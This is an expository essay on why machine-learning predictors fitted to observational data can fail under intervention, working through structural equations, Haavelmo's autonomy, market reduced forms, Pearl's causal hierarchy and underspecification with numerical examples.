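# Causal mechanisms and reduced-form models in machine learning: why learned predictors can fail when inputs are set by intervention

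## What a learned predictor captures, and what a causal mechanism is

Machine learning usually builds a predictor by fitting a function to recorded examples, so that the function returns roughly the outcome that went with each input. Causal inference, a field shared by statistics, econometrics and computer science, uses the same records to estimate what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the input. A function can predict recorded outcomes very well and still predict the effect of such a change badly. Economists had worked out much of the reason by the 1940s.

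The LessWrong post *Gears vs Behavior* describes a closed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contestants train models on 70% of several hundred thousand paired readings of crank and wheel, and the organisers keep the other 30% hidden as a test. The winning model, a blend of several teams' entries, predicts the wheel very precisely. Then someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than anyone had turned it by hand, or flips a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears and that nobody had touched while the readings were collected. The test data included neither event, so the model's high score doesn't show how well it would predict the wheel after either one.

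The motor and the switch cause different problems. With the motor, the gears stay the same, but the readings include no examples in the range of the new speeds. Anyone who could see the gears could still use their ratio to predict the result. The switch changes what is inside the box, so even a familiar crank speed gives a new result.

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to make nearly the same point. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can yield an accurate curve linking pressure on the throttle to top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the curve doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may stop holding as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo, who took the term from the economist Ragnar Frisch, called this a relation with little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction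 have far more autonomy, since they describe one part of the car whatever the other parts are doing.

### A system of three equations

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, simulate a system small enough to work through by hand. Their variables are abstract, but a medical reading makes them easier to follow. Let S be the severity of a patient's illness, X the dose that the doctor gives, and Y how well the patient recovers, each measured from its average:

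- S = U₁
- X = S + 0.1 U₂
- Y = 2X − 3S + 0.1 U₃

The U's are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug and rarely depart from that habit. An extra unit of drug improves recovery by 2, and an extra unit of severity worsens it by 3.

Each line describes a mechanism, the part of the process that determines one variable from its direct causes and noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the general form as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Xᵢ and Uᵢ is the noise. Together the lines form a structural model. "Structural" means we assume that one can replace any single equation while the others stay the same. The data-generating process is the real process behind the dataset, in this case the illness, the doctors and the drug. There is no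 absolute answer to how finely to divide the world into mechanisms. The line for recovery summarizes a good deal of pharmacology, and Haavelmo conceded that any such system might follow from a more basic one that would still hold under more kinds of change.

Suppose now that the hospital's records contain doses and recoveries but leave out severity. A learned predictor is a function f fitted to such a sample to make the average error as small as possible:

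(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and ℓ measures the error on one of them, for instance as a squared difference. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that ERM has strong theoretical support when every record comes independently from one distribution. However, ERM pools the records regardless of their source.

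With squared error, a flexible enough function and plenty of data, a predictor learned by ERM approaches E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among the cases in which X happened to be x. In the hospital example, this average is −0.97x (the slope is 2 − 3/1.01), and the line accounts for about 90% of the variance in recovery. The same relationship will hold for new patients from the same hospital. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) argues that in machine learning a model is good if it does well on held-out data, while natural scientists want to know about the hidden structure behind the data. The hospital model succeeds by the held-out standard because patients on higher doses do recover less well, even though the drug helps recovery.

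### Seeing a value and setting it

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. *CAFÉ* (2025) defines it as replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant and leaving the remaining mechanisms unchanged. In the hospital example, this means replacing the second equation with X = x. Severity still averages zero across patients, so the third equation gives E[Y | do(X = x)] = 2x.

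Observing a dose one unit above average therefore lowers expected recovery by 0.97, while giving such a dose raises it by 2. The difference is due to severity, which is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome. In the records, a high dose is evidence that the patient was very sick, but a dose assigned by coin flip carries no information about severity. Nee and colleagues drew 400 observational and 400 randomised samples in each of 400 repetitions, and the positive response appeared despite the strong negative association.

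*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes how seeing X would change one's belief about Y from how acting on X would change Y. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. With the gearbox, this difference does not appear within the speeds people tried, because whoever turned the crank was already setting it from outside.

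An intervention also doesn't have to be anyone's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human action. A shortage that cut doses without regard to severity would qualify. An intervention can change how a variable responds to its causes, or how much noise it has, without fixing its value.

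Softer changes of this kind are one reason environments differ. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a state or a period, with its own distribution of the same variables. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the spread of weather station altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the predictor is used on.

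A second hospital might treat the same illness with the same drug, but have doctors who follow severity only loosely, so that X = S + U₂. The slope of recovery on dose is then 2 − 3/2 = +0.5, so the first hospital's predictor has the wrong sign there. Pooling the data does not help much. ERM on equal numbers of records from the two hospitals gives a slope of about 0.007, which would suggest that dose hardly matters. That slope is wrong for both hospitals and far from the drug's actual effect.

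The word "counterfactual" is confusing because people use it in two senses. A counterfactual input is one whose value was set differently from how the process behind the training data would have set it, such as a dose chosen by coin flip. In the strict sense, a counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Schölkopf and colleagues contrast an interventional question, how the probability of heart failure changes if a patient takes up regular exercise, with a counterfactual one, whether a given patient would have had heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier.

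Answering the strict kind of question takes three steps, which *CAFÉ* lists as abduction, action and prediction. For a patient with S = 1, X = 1.1 and Y = −0.7, abduction means working out the noise from these values. The third equation without its noise gives 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, so this patient's noise must have added 0.1. Action means setting the dose to 0 while keeping the severity and the noise, and prediction means recomputing recovery, which would have been −2.9. By contrast, the average recovery over all patients under do(X = 0) is 0.

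### Three uses of "reduced form"

Critics of machine learning often call its models "reduced-form", a term economists use in at least three ways. Each gives a different number for the hospital system.

In its strict econometric use, a reduced form is a structural model solved so that the outcomes depend only on outside variables and noise. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, writes it as y = G(v), with v standing for everything, observed or not, that determines the outcomes y. The textbook case is a market, where supply and demand fix price and quantity together. In the hospital, putting the second equation into the third gives

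Y = −S + 0.2 U₂ + 0.1 U₃

The coefficient of −1 is the sum of the harm from a unit of severity (−3) and the benefit of the extra dose it prompts (+2). It correctly gives the causal effect of a one-unit rise in severity on recovery if doctors respond as they always have, but not once they change how they respond. In the lecture slides *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, Haile (2021) makes the general point that a true reduced form can be used to answer any counterfactual question that leaves the mapping from outside variables and noise to outcomes unchanged.

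People loosely use "reduced form" for any fitted relation that does not separate the mechanisms. The working paper *Behavioral and Descriptive Forms of Choice Models* documents this colloquial use of the term for merely descriptive results. In this sense, the hospital's reduced form is the slope of −0.97, which describes the records correctly but gives the wrong sign for the drug's effect. The term also has this loose sense when applied to machine learning. For example, Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, contrasts structural models of an economy with "reduced-form learners" to restate the Lucas critique, the argument that relations fitted under one policy may not hold after the policy changes. Xu's usage keeps some of the strict meaning, because the learner fits a single function that already combines the economy's workings with the policy rule.

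Applied economists now often use "reduced-form" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe an effect measured with a randomised trial or a natural experiment (an event that happened to assign some treatment more or less at random). Lewbel calls these methods "causal reduced form" to distinguish the two meanings. If a supply failure had assigned doses to patients at random, regardless of severity, an economist could regress recovery on dose and report +2. That estimate would be causal, even though the regression is as simple as the one that gave −0.97.

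Haile considers most current uses of "reduced form" in applied economics wrong or incoherent, and would classify every causal estimate as structural because each depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Many economists would find that too severe. Still, the label fits −1, −0.97 and +2 in the same hospital, so it is of little use unless the writer says which meaning is intended.

### The claim in a form that can be tested

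In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] under the observational distribution, and interventional accuracy as the same expectation under the distribution that holds after an intervention. Measuring both losses for a given predictor and intervention tests the thesis that good prediction on the training distribution does not by itself imply good prediction under intervention.

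The predictor that uses only the dose has an expected squared error of about 0.10 in the original hospital. When doses are assigned at random with variance 1, the same function's error rises to 17.8. About 8.8 of that comes from the wrong slope. The other 9.0 would remain even with the correct rule, 2x, because doses no longer indicate who is very sick.

A single example like this refutes the general implication. How often and how badly real predictors fail in this way is an empirical question, and the thesis is not that they always do. If the hospital adds severity to its records, ERM on dose and severity together recovers the coefficients 2 and −3 with an error of about 0.01, even though the training procedure was given no information about causes. The error stays at 0.01 when the doses are random. However, the records cannot establish that severity was the only confounder.

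In a table comparing model types, Schölkopf and colleagues put "no" for whether statistical models can predict under distribution shift or intervention. This is better read as "not guaranteed" than as "will fail", because the regression that includes severity would still predict correctly under intervention. *Gears vs Behavior* acknowledges that models without gears can predict very well when data is abundant and shifts or changes to the system aren't a concern. Binkyte and colleagues, who argue strongly for causal methods, also accept that purely statistical ones may suffice when there is only one requirement to meet and the possible changes are limited.

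In Xu's simulated economies, learned models had normalised errors of roughly 0.004 to 0.08 on familiar states, but under extreme shocks the errors of the most flexible architectures rose to about 3 to 4. When a new policy rule narrowed the range of states the economy visited, however, models trained only under the old rule still had small errors.

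## From structural equations to a reduced form: a market worked through with numbers

In the hospital example, causes ran one way, with severity affecting the dose and both affecting recovery. In a market, price and quantity are determined together, so a fitted relation between them is harder to interpret. Two straight lines, one for supply and one for demand, are enough to show the difficulty.

Take a good that trades every day at a price P, with Q units sold and a tax t that sellers pay on each unit:

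- Demand: Q = 120 − 2P + u
- Supply: Q = P − t + v

Buyers want two fewer units for each one-unit rise in the price. Sellers respond to what they keep, the price minus the tax, and offer one more unit for each one-unit rise in that amount. The terms u and v stand for whatever else affects buyers and sellers from day to day. They average zero and are independent of each other. Both equations are mechanisms because each describes what one side of the market would do at any price, including prices that never occur.

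Neither line determines the price alone. It moves until the two quantities match:

120 − 2P + u = P − t + v

Collecting the P terms gives 3P = 120 + t + u − v. Dividing by 3, and then putting the price back into either line, gives the solution:

- P = 40 + t/3 + (u − v)/3
- Q = 40 − 2t/3 + (u + 2v)/3

This is a reduced form in the strict sense because only the tax and the noise appear on the right-hand side. On an average day without a tax, 40 units sell at a price of 40. A tax of 15 per unit raises the price to 45, leaves sellers with 30 per unit, and cuts sales to 30 units.

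### What a regression of quantity on price finds

Suppose the market has never had a tax, and an analyst has years of daily prices and quantities. A least-squares line through them has a slope equal to the covariance of P and Q divided by the variance of P. Writing σᵤ² and σᵥ² for the variances of u and v, the solved equations give

slope = (σᵤ² − 2σᵥ²) / (σᵤ² + σᵥ²)

If the variances are equal, the slope is −1/2 and the line is Q = 60 − P/2. This slope is an average of the demand slope, −2, and the supply slope, +1, weighted by how much each side of the market fluctuates. If only buyers fluctuated, every point would lie on the supply line and the slope would be +1, whereas if only sellers did, the points would lie on the demand line. When the variance of u is twice that of v, the slope is zero and price appears unrelated to sales. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the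 same average.

Trygve Haavelmo published the general formula in 1943. Bjerkholt (2010) reproduces it in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* for the pair Y = aX + ε₁ and X = bY + ε₂, where the slope of Y on X is (bσ₁² + aσ₂²) / (b²σ₁² + σ₂²). With a = −2, b = 1 and equal variances, the slope is again −1/2.

The fitted line is still useful. If nobody interferes with the market and tomorrow's price is 50, the best linear prediction from price is 35 units. Because the line slopes downward and passes through the market's average point, an analyst could easily mistake it for the demand curve.

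Suppose the government fixes the price at 50. Buyers want 120 − 100 = 20 units, but the regression predicts 35. Its prediction is 15 units higher because it describes days when the market reaches 50 by itself. On those days u − v must equal 30, which with equal variances means that u = 15 and v = −15 on average, so buyers are unusually keen and sellers unusually short of goods. Fixing the price at 50 does not make buyers keener, so the extra 15 units of demand are absent.

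At that price sellers want to sell 50 units, 30 more than buyers want to buy. Sales are 20 if the government lets this surplus go unsold and 50 if it buys the surplus, and the regression predicts neither number.

### When the strict reduced form is enough

Suppose instead that the tax changed many times during the sample, for reasons unrelated to u or v. Regressing Q on t then gives −2/3, the coefficient in the solved equation. The analyst can correctly predict that a new tax of 15 will cut average sales from 40 to 30, without modeling supply or demand. Any flexible predictor trained on taxes and sales would learn the same relation. The relation is reduced-form, and it gives the correct effect of the intervention.

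The regression gives the true effect only if the tax is set independently of demand. If the authorities had raised the tax by one unit for every unit that demand rose above normal, the same regression would have given −1/3, half the true effect.

Suppose next that a rival product disappears and buyers become less sensitive to price, so that the demand slope changes from −2 to −1. The new demand line is Q = 120 − P + u, and solving again gives

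Q = 60 − t/2 + (u + v)/2

The coefficient on the tax is now −1/2. Average sales under a tax of 15 are 52.5, while the old regression still predicts 30. Someone who had the two structural equations could have changed the demand slope to −1 and solved them again to get the new coefficient before any new sales. The equations don't predict the change in buyers' habits, so the new slope has to come from another source. But knowing the new slope isn't enough to update the old coefficient on its own, because −2/3 doesn't determine how much of the response came from buyers and how much from sellers. A market with a demand slope of −1 and a supply slope of +2 would also have produced −2/3.

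### Autonomy

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist whose assistant had been Haavelmo, was explaining this problem to colleagues by 1936. Two years later, Jan Tinbergen presented a large set of equations fitted to business-cycle data for the League of Nations. Frisch's memorandum *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938) praised the work as perhaps the most important recent step in the field, but denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle. Tinbergen had largely assumed that equations fitted to data were the same kind of equations as those of theory.

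Haavelmo turned the objection into a general argument in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, the work with the car and throttle example. When a system of m equations determines m variables, given some others from outside, the solved system describes how the variables move together just as well as the original one. If one of the original equations is replaced, the other m − 1 still hold, by definition, but in general the whole solved system changes. When buyers became less sensitive to price, for example, the supply line stayed the same, but the formulas for both price and quantity changed.

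Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy by the range of structures in which it would hold, compared with all the structures that might conceivably come about. A "confluent" relation, derived by combining others, never has more autonomy than those relations and usually has less. The demand line holds whatever happens to sellers or to the tax. The equation Q = 40 − 2t/3 holds, on average, for new tax rates but fails if either slope changes. The regression line Q = 60 − P/2 fails once there is a tax. If t began to vary independently, with the same variance as u and v, the slope of quantity on price would move from −1/2 to −1.

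Haavelmo also explained why fitted relations tend to look simpler than theory suggests. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor did. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset it accounts for. In the years without a tax, the tax had a potential influence of −2/3 and a factual influence of zero, so anyone choosing variables by how well they predict would have dropped it. Haavelmo wrote that this leads economists to discard the parts of a theory that would later have explained an apparent break in the data.

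One of the book's examples concerns banks, and in it the fitted relation has the wrong sign. When lending runs ahead of saving, new money enters the economy and prices rise. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it slows the rise. But suppose that banks protect themselves by raising the rate whenever they see lending run ahead. Let k be the strength with which prices respond to the excess lending, and c the speed with which banks respond to it. Combining the two relations gives

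change in price level = (k/c) × change in interest rate

Both k and c are positive, so prices and interest rates rise together in the records. A banker who concluded that a higher rate raises prices would be wrong, because a higher rate lowers them. The relation holds only while the banks keep to their policy, and a banker who used it to set rates would be departing from that policy.

You can't tell this from the form of the equation. Haavelmo insisted that autonomy is not a mathematical property and that finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition. A long record of success doesn't prove autonomy either, because a relation can persist for years if nothing happens to disrupt it. Testing a predictor on held-out data from the same source measures this kind of persistence.

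Economists went on using "autonomy" in slightly different ways. In the discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker suggests that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x. In the example, the link would be the −2 rather than the −1/2. Another speaker compared Frisch's sense, a feature that stays the same when other things change, with that of Tjalling Koopmans, who called an equation autonomous if one could move it from one model to another.

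### Fixing a price and conditioning on it

Haavelmo's 1943 article raised the question of what the a in Y = aX + ε₁ means if it is not the slope of average Y on observed X. Haavelmo answered it by considering government planning instead of passive prediction.

The article's main example, slightly simplified here, is household spending. Households spend 0.6 of each extra unit of income, and total income is the sum of consumption and investment. If the noise in consumption and in investment is equally large, a regression of consumption on income gives 0.8 rather than 0.6, because extra consumption also raises income. Now suppose the government adjusts its own spending to hold income at a chosen level, whatever households and firms do. Consumption can then no longer raise income, and each unit the government adds to the chosen level raises expected consumption by 0.6. The government therefore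 needs the 0.6 for planning, though a forecaster who sees only income, in an economy that runs as before, does better with the 0.8.

Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, treats this as the origin of the modern theory of intervention. Pearl reads a structural equation as a description of a hypothetical experiment, in which a is the slope of E[Y | do(X = x)]. To represent a policy, Haavelmo added an adjustable term to the equation for the controlled variable. In 1960 Strotz and Wold instead deleted the equation, an approach that led to the do-operator. If a government keeps the market price at 50 by buying units itself, its purchases are such an added term, and the sellers' 50 units equal the buyers' 20 plus the government's 30. Deleting the condition that supply equals demand and setting P = 50 also gives 20 units for buyers.

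The idea was slow to spread. Pearl recounts a 1992 dispute between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth. Goldberger held that ax is the expected value of Y if x were fixed. Wermuth replied that it can't be, since ax differs from E[Y | X = x]. Both quoted Haavelmo. Pearl thinks both had a point, because the coefficient has meaning as the result of an experiment but not as a property of the joint distribution of the data.

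Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, make the distinction with ordinary averages. Write Q(50) for the quantity that buyers want when someone fixes the price at 50. Then

- conditioning: E[Q | P = 50] = 120 − 100 + E[u | P = 50] = 20 + 15 = 35
- fixing: E[Q(50)] = 120 − 100 + E[u] = 20 + 0 = 20

Conditioning on a price of 50 averages only over the noise values that would have produced that price, while fixing the price at 50 averages over all noise values. The two averages agree if price is independent of the noise u. Otherwise, the least squares slope equals the causal slope plus cov(P, u)/var(P). In this market that is −2 + 3/2, which gives the −1/2 found earlier.

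To bring fixing within ordinary probability, Heckman and Pinto add a hypothetical variable that is independent of everything else and put it into the outcome equation where the real one stood. Conditioning on the new variable is then the same as fixing the old one. The substitution can target a single causal link, whereas the do-operator sets a variable for everything that depends on it. One could fix the price that buyers face, for instance, and leave sellers' receipts alone. (Haavelmo never wrote of "fixing" a variable, as Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, acknowledge; the word is theirs.)

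They present their version as a rival to Pearl's. They object that Pearl's framework relies on graphs without loops, while price and quantity in a market depend on each other. That seems overstated for this example, since Pearl applies the procedure directly to Haavelmo's two simultaneous equations, and both accounts give 20 units at a price of 50. Their more serious objection is that methods based only on the graph don't use restrictions on the form of the equations, such as additivity, which economists often rely on to estimate a slope at all.

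### Which knowledge a decision needs

Haavelmo's ideas reached most economists through the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that Jacob Marschak directed from 1943. Marschak had already named the distinction in 1941, when, according to Bjerkholt, he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money to employ Haavelmo. He called inference "meteorological" if it predicts events that nobody controls and "engineering" if it estimates the effects of a policy. He warned that the regression coefficients suited to the two types often have quite different values. Marschak later wrote that economists have the aims of an engineer but the data of a meteorologist.

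Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, took the strictest position in the group. Reviewing a large statistical study of business cycles by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, he argued that such measurements can't guide economic policy without a theory of how people behave. The tax example suggests this is too strong. An analyst can advise on the next tax knowing only that the tax varied independently and that the market is otherwise unchanged. This still assumes something about how the data arose, but far less than a theory of buyers and sellers would.

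Marschak's 1953 essay, which opens the Commission's second volume on econometric method, gave a more accommodating answer. Knowledge is useful if it helps someone make the best decision, so how much one needs depends on the decision. Marschak asked what a monopolist must know to choose the most profitable output, and what a government must know to choose the tax on the monopolist's product. The answers depend on what has varied in the past and what is about to change. If the structure stays the same, a relation fitted to past data may be enough for both.

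In the market, the right number also depends on the task. A dealer who wants to forecast tomorrow's sales from tomorrow's price, with nobody intervening, should use −1/2, and would do worse with the true demand slope. A treasury that changes a tax needs −2/3, provided that the tax varied independently in the past and both buyers and sellers behave as they did then. A government that plans to hold the price at 50 needs the demand slope, and also the supply slope if it plans to buy the surplus. Only a treasury that expects buyers' behavior to change needs to solve the whole system again. Estimating every mechanism takes more data and more assumptions, and would be wasted effort for the dealer.

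Economists now call this principle Marschak's maxim, but the part about autonomy nearly disappeared. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, finds that the Cowles Commission adopted mainly Haavelmo's treatment of simultaneous equations. Haavelmo usually wrote of "confluent" relations, but the profession settled on "reduced" forms, a term from a 1943 paper by Henry Mann and Abraham Wald. Marschak's essay discussed what happens when autonomy fails, but by Hoover's account the subject became a major concern again only in 1976, when Robert Lucas credited Marschak but not Haavelmo.

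A planner who needs both slopes still has to find their values. Marschak encountered this problem in May 1943 while working through Haavelmo's article. He pointed out in a letter to Haavelmo that, for a bare two-equation market, choosing the demand slope that best fits the data leads to the same condition as choosing the supply slope that best fits, which leaves one equation for two unknowns.

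## Why the training sample does not determine the mechanism

A quantity is identifiable if the stated kind of data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. The two slopes Marschak wanted are not identifiable from prices and quantities alone, however many days the records cover.

The same problem arises when causes run only one way, and a learned predictor inherits it.

### Three models of the same data

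Suppose a survey finds that people who walk more are in a better mood. Let X be how much a person walks and Y their mood, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8 (much higher than a real survey would find). If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, or bell-shaped, then the two variances of 1 and the correlation describe everything that further surveys of this kind could show. At least three structural models produce exactly this distribution. The N's are independent Gaussian noise:

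- Walking improves mood: X = N₁ and Y = 0.8X + N₂, with noise variances of 1 and 0.36.
- Mood makes people walk: Y = N₁ and X = 0.8Y + N₂, with the same noise variances.
- Health affects both: X = 0.6U + N₁ and Y = 0.5X + 0.5U + N₂, with noise variances of 0.64 and 0.2. The survey did not record health, U, which has variance 1.

In the health model, the covariance of X and Y is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the variance of Y is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, as required. Under either model, the expected mood of a person observed with X = 2 is 1.6.

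Suppose a scheme gets everyone to walk two standard deviations more than the average, written do(X = 2). If walking improves mood, average mood rises to 1.6. If mood makes people walk, average mood stays at 0. If walking improves mood and health affects both, average mood rises to 1.0, because the scheme brings the direct benefit of walking without making anyone healthier.

A larger survey would estimate the 0.8 more precisely but would not help choose between the mechanisms. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what machine learning needs before it can discover mechanisms, proves that this is true for samples of any size. When two mechanisms produce the same data, any rule for choosing an answer gives a particular answer as often under one mechanism as under the other. If the right answers differ, the rule must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the mechanisms.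 With three such mechanisms, each with a different right answer, the rule must be wrong at least two thirds of the time under one of them.

Many more than three mechanisms could have produced the survey data. For example, a hidden cause that correlates 0.95 with walking could produce the same data even if each extra unit of walking worsened mood by a full unit. If nothing limits how strongly the hidden cause correlates with walking, any effect of walking on mood is compatible with the data.

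Recording more variables doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares two chains of yes-or-no variables. In one chain Z copies X and Y copies Z, and in the other Z copies Y and X copies Z, with occasional copying errors. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two chains produce identical records. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 if the chain runs from X to Y, and 0.5 if it runs from Y to X.

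### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions like those about the hospital into three levels: association (seeing X), intervention (setting X) and counterfactuals in the strict sense. Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how much the answers at these levels can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop.

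Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it. Someone who knows the mechanisms can calculate all these figures, but the first two alone would suggest that the drug helps.

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural models without loops over a fixed list of observed variables, each with finitely many values. For a given true model, Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. They prove that collapse almost never happens, meaning that its probability is zero if the true model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over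 these models.

Between association and intervention, the theorem holds for every model, not just almost every model. Each has a rival that produces the same observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the data contain a dependence, a hidden common cause can account for all of it in the rival. If the data contain none, the rival can include an effect that doesn't show up in them. Suppose two fair coins determine each patient's treatment and recovery. The doctor treats the patient if the coins match, and the patient recovers if the first coin shows heads. Patients whose coins show tails and then heads would also recover if treated, but they never are, because their coins don't match. Treatment and recovery are then independent in the records, although treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

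Experiments usually don't settle counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case had the input been different. They do in some cases, such as when X is a coin flip and Y always copies it exactly. But if a trial finds that 50% of patients survive with or without a treatment, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died and kill the half who would have survived. A treated patient who died would have died anyway if the treatment does nothing, but would have survived without it if the second explanation is correct.

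The theorem rules out any method that can answer every question about interventions from observational data alone, whatever the mechanisms are. It does not rule out causal inference from observational data with added assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way. It also doesn't cover markets with feedback or continuous variables like mood, although the walking example proves the same point directly for one such case. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result using a different definition of a negligible set of models. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that neural networks can represent any such structural model, and that the theorem still holds for them. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those of associational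 analysis.

### Where the training data contain no cases

In the walking example, all three models have the same best predictor, 0.8x, but different causal mechanisms. With other data, the best predictor is also uncertain.

Suppose the doctors in the earlier hospital always gave a dose X equal to severity S, and the records include both. Apart from noise, recovery is 2X − 3S, but −X and −S fit the records equally well because X equals S for every patient. For a patient of average severity who gets one extra unit of the drug, the three formulas predict +2, −1 and 0. The records include every confounder, but they lack overlap because they contain no patient whose dose and severity differ.

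McCormick's general argument is that any function that fits the data can be changed by adding a smooth bump in a region that contains no data. The new function fits equally well but gives different predictions in that region, so choosing between the two requires an assumption about the function's shape. Datasets with many inputs usually leave large regions empty because the inputs vary together.

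In a simulation with 20 inputs, McCormick made the second input nearly a copy of the first and trained 10 neural networks, 8 random forests and 4 boosted-tree models. Their squared errors on test data were all about 0.003 to 0.005, close to the 0.0025 that noise alone would cause. When McCormick varied the second input and held the others fixed, the models' predictions differed widely, although the true response was a straight line with a gentle slope.

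### When the model has the wrong shape

A model may also be unable to represent the true relation. Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Suppose Y = X², with no noise. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94% of the variance. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best slope is 5. At X = 3, the line fitted to the lower range predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9.

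Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits the noise. More points between 0 and 1 would only bring the slope closer to 1. No slope is correct, and the best one depends on the distribution of inputs. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) suggests defining misspecification as this dependence. If the model has the right form, the best fit is the same wherever the inputs fall.

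A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that a capable learner would soon switch from a straight line to a quadratic. That would resolve this example, but flexibility helps only where there are data. A neural network could fit the curve almost perfectly between 0 and 1 and still predict any value at X = 3.

Flexible models also help less when a relevant variable is unobserved. Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers from purchases how much consumers value different drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but if the data don't include temperature, the model may attribute that preference to another variable that is correlated with it. The model could then predict purchases well but be wrong about what consumers want, so it could also be wrong about the effect of a new price.

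Steinhardt's remedy is to call parameters good if they predict well in many counterfactual settings, including the interventions of interest. Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in a comment that he did not see how counterfactuals get around misspecification. He wrote that an analyst who wants to know a counterfactual must still specify a model to estimate it. Shpitser seems right, because Steinhardt's proposal sets a better standard of success but does not supply data for the counterfactual settings. Shpitser recommended estimators that combine two models and stay correct if either one is well specified, which lowers the risk from misspecification but does not remove it.

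### Identical training, different behavior

If several predictors fit the data about equally well, something other than the data must determine which one training returns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with nearly the same held-out accuracy. They showed that which predictor it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

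D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair of values, and less than 5% under the second. They fitted the model by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

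For larger systems, they trained the same model repeatedly, confirmed that the copies had similar held-out accuracy, and then ran "stress tests" on altered or unfamiliar inputs. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, which differed only in the random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

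Thirty copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, were much more accurate on average but did not reliably behave alike. Their spread in accuracy was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on low-contrast images, where it was more than twice that of ResNet-50.

The medical and language tests gave similar results:

- Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set.
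- The team trained the language model BERT from scratch 5 times and adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate. When the sentences mentioned an occupation, the correlation between the models' gender preferences and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
- Fifteen models predicted kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. Shifting the recorded time of day and removing unrelated blood tests made the predictions worse, by amounts that differed from model to model.

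These models are older and smaller than current ones, so the size of the spread may differ in newer models. Some of the evidence was also weak. Copies of a skin-disease classifier differed systematically on only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues called that analysis exploratory.

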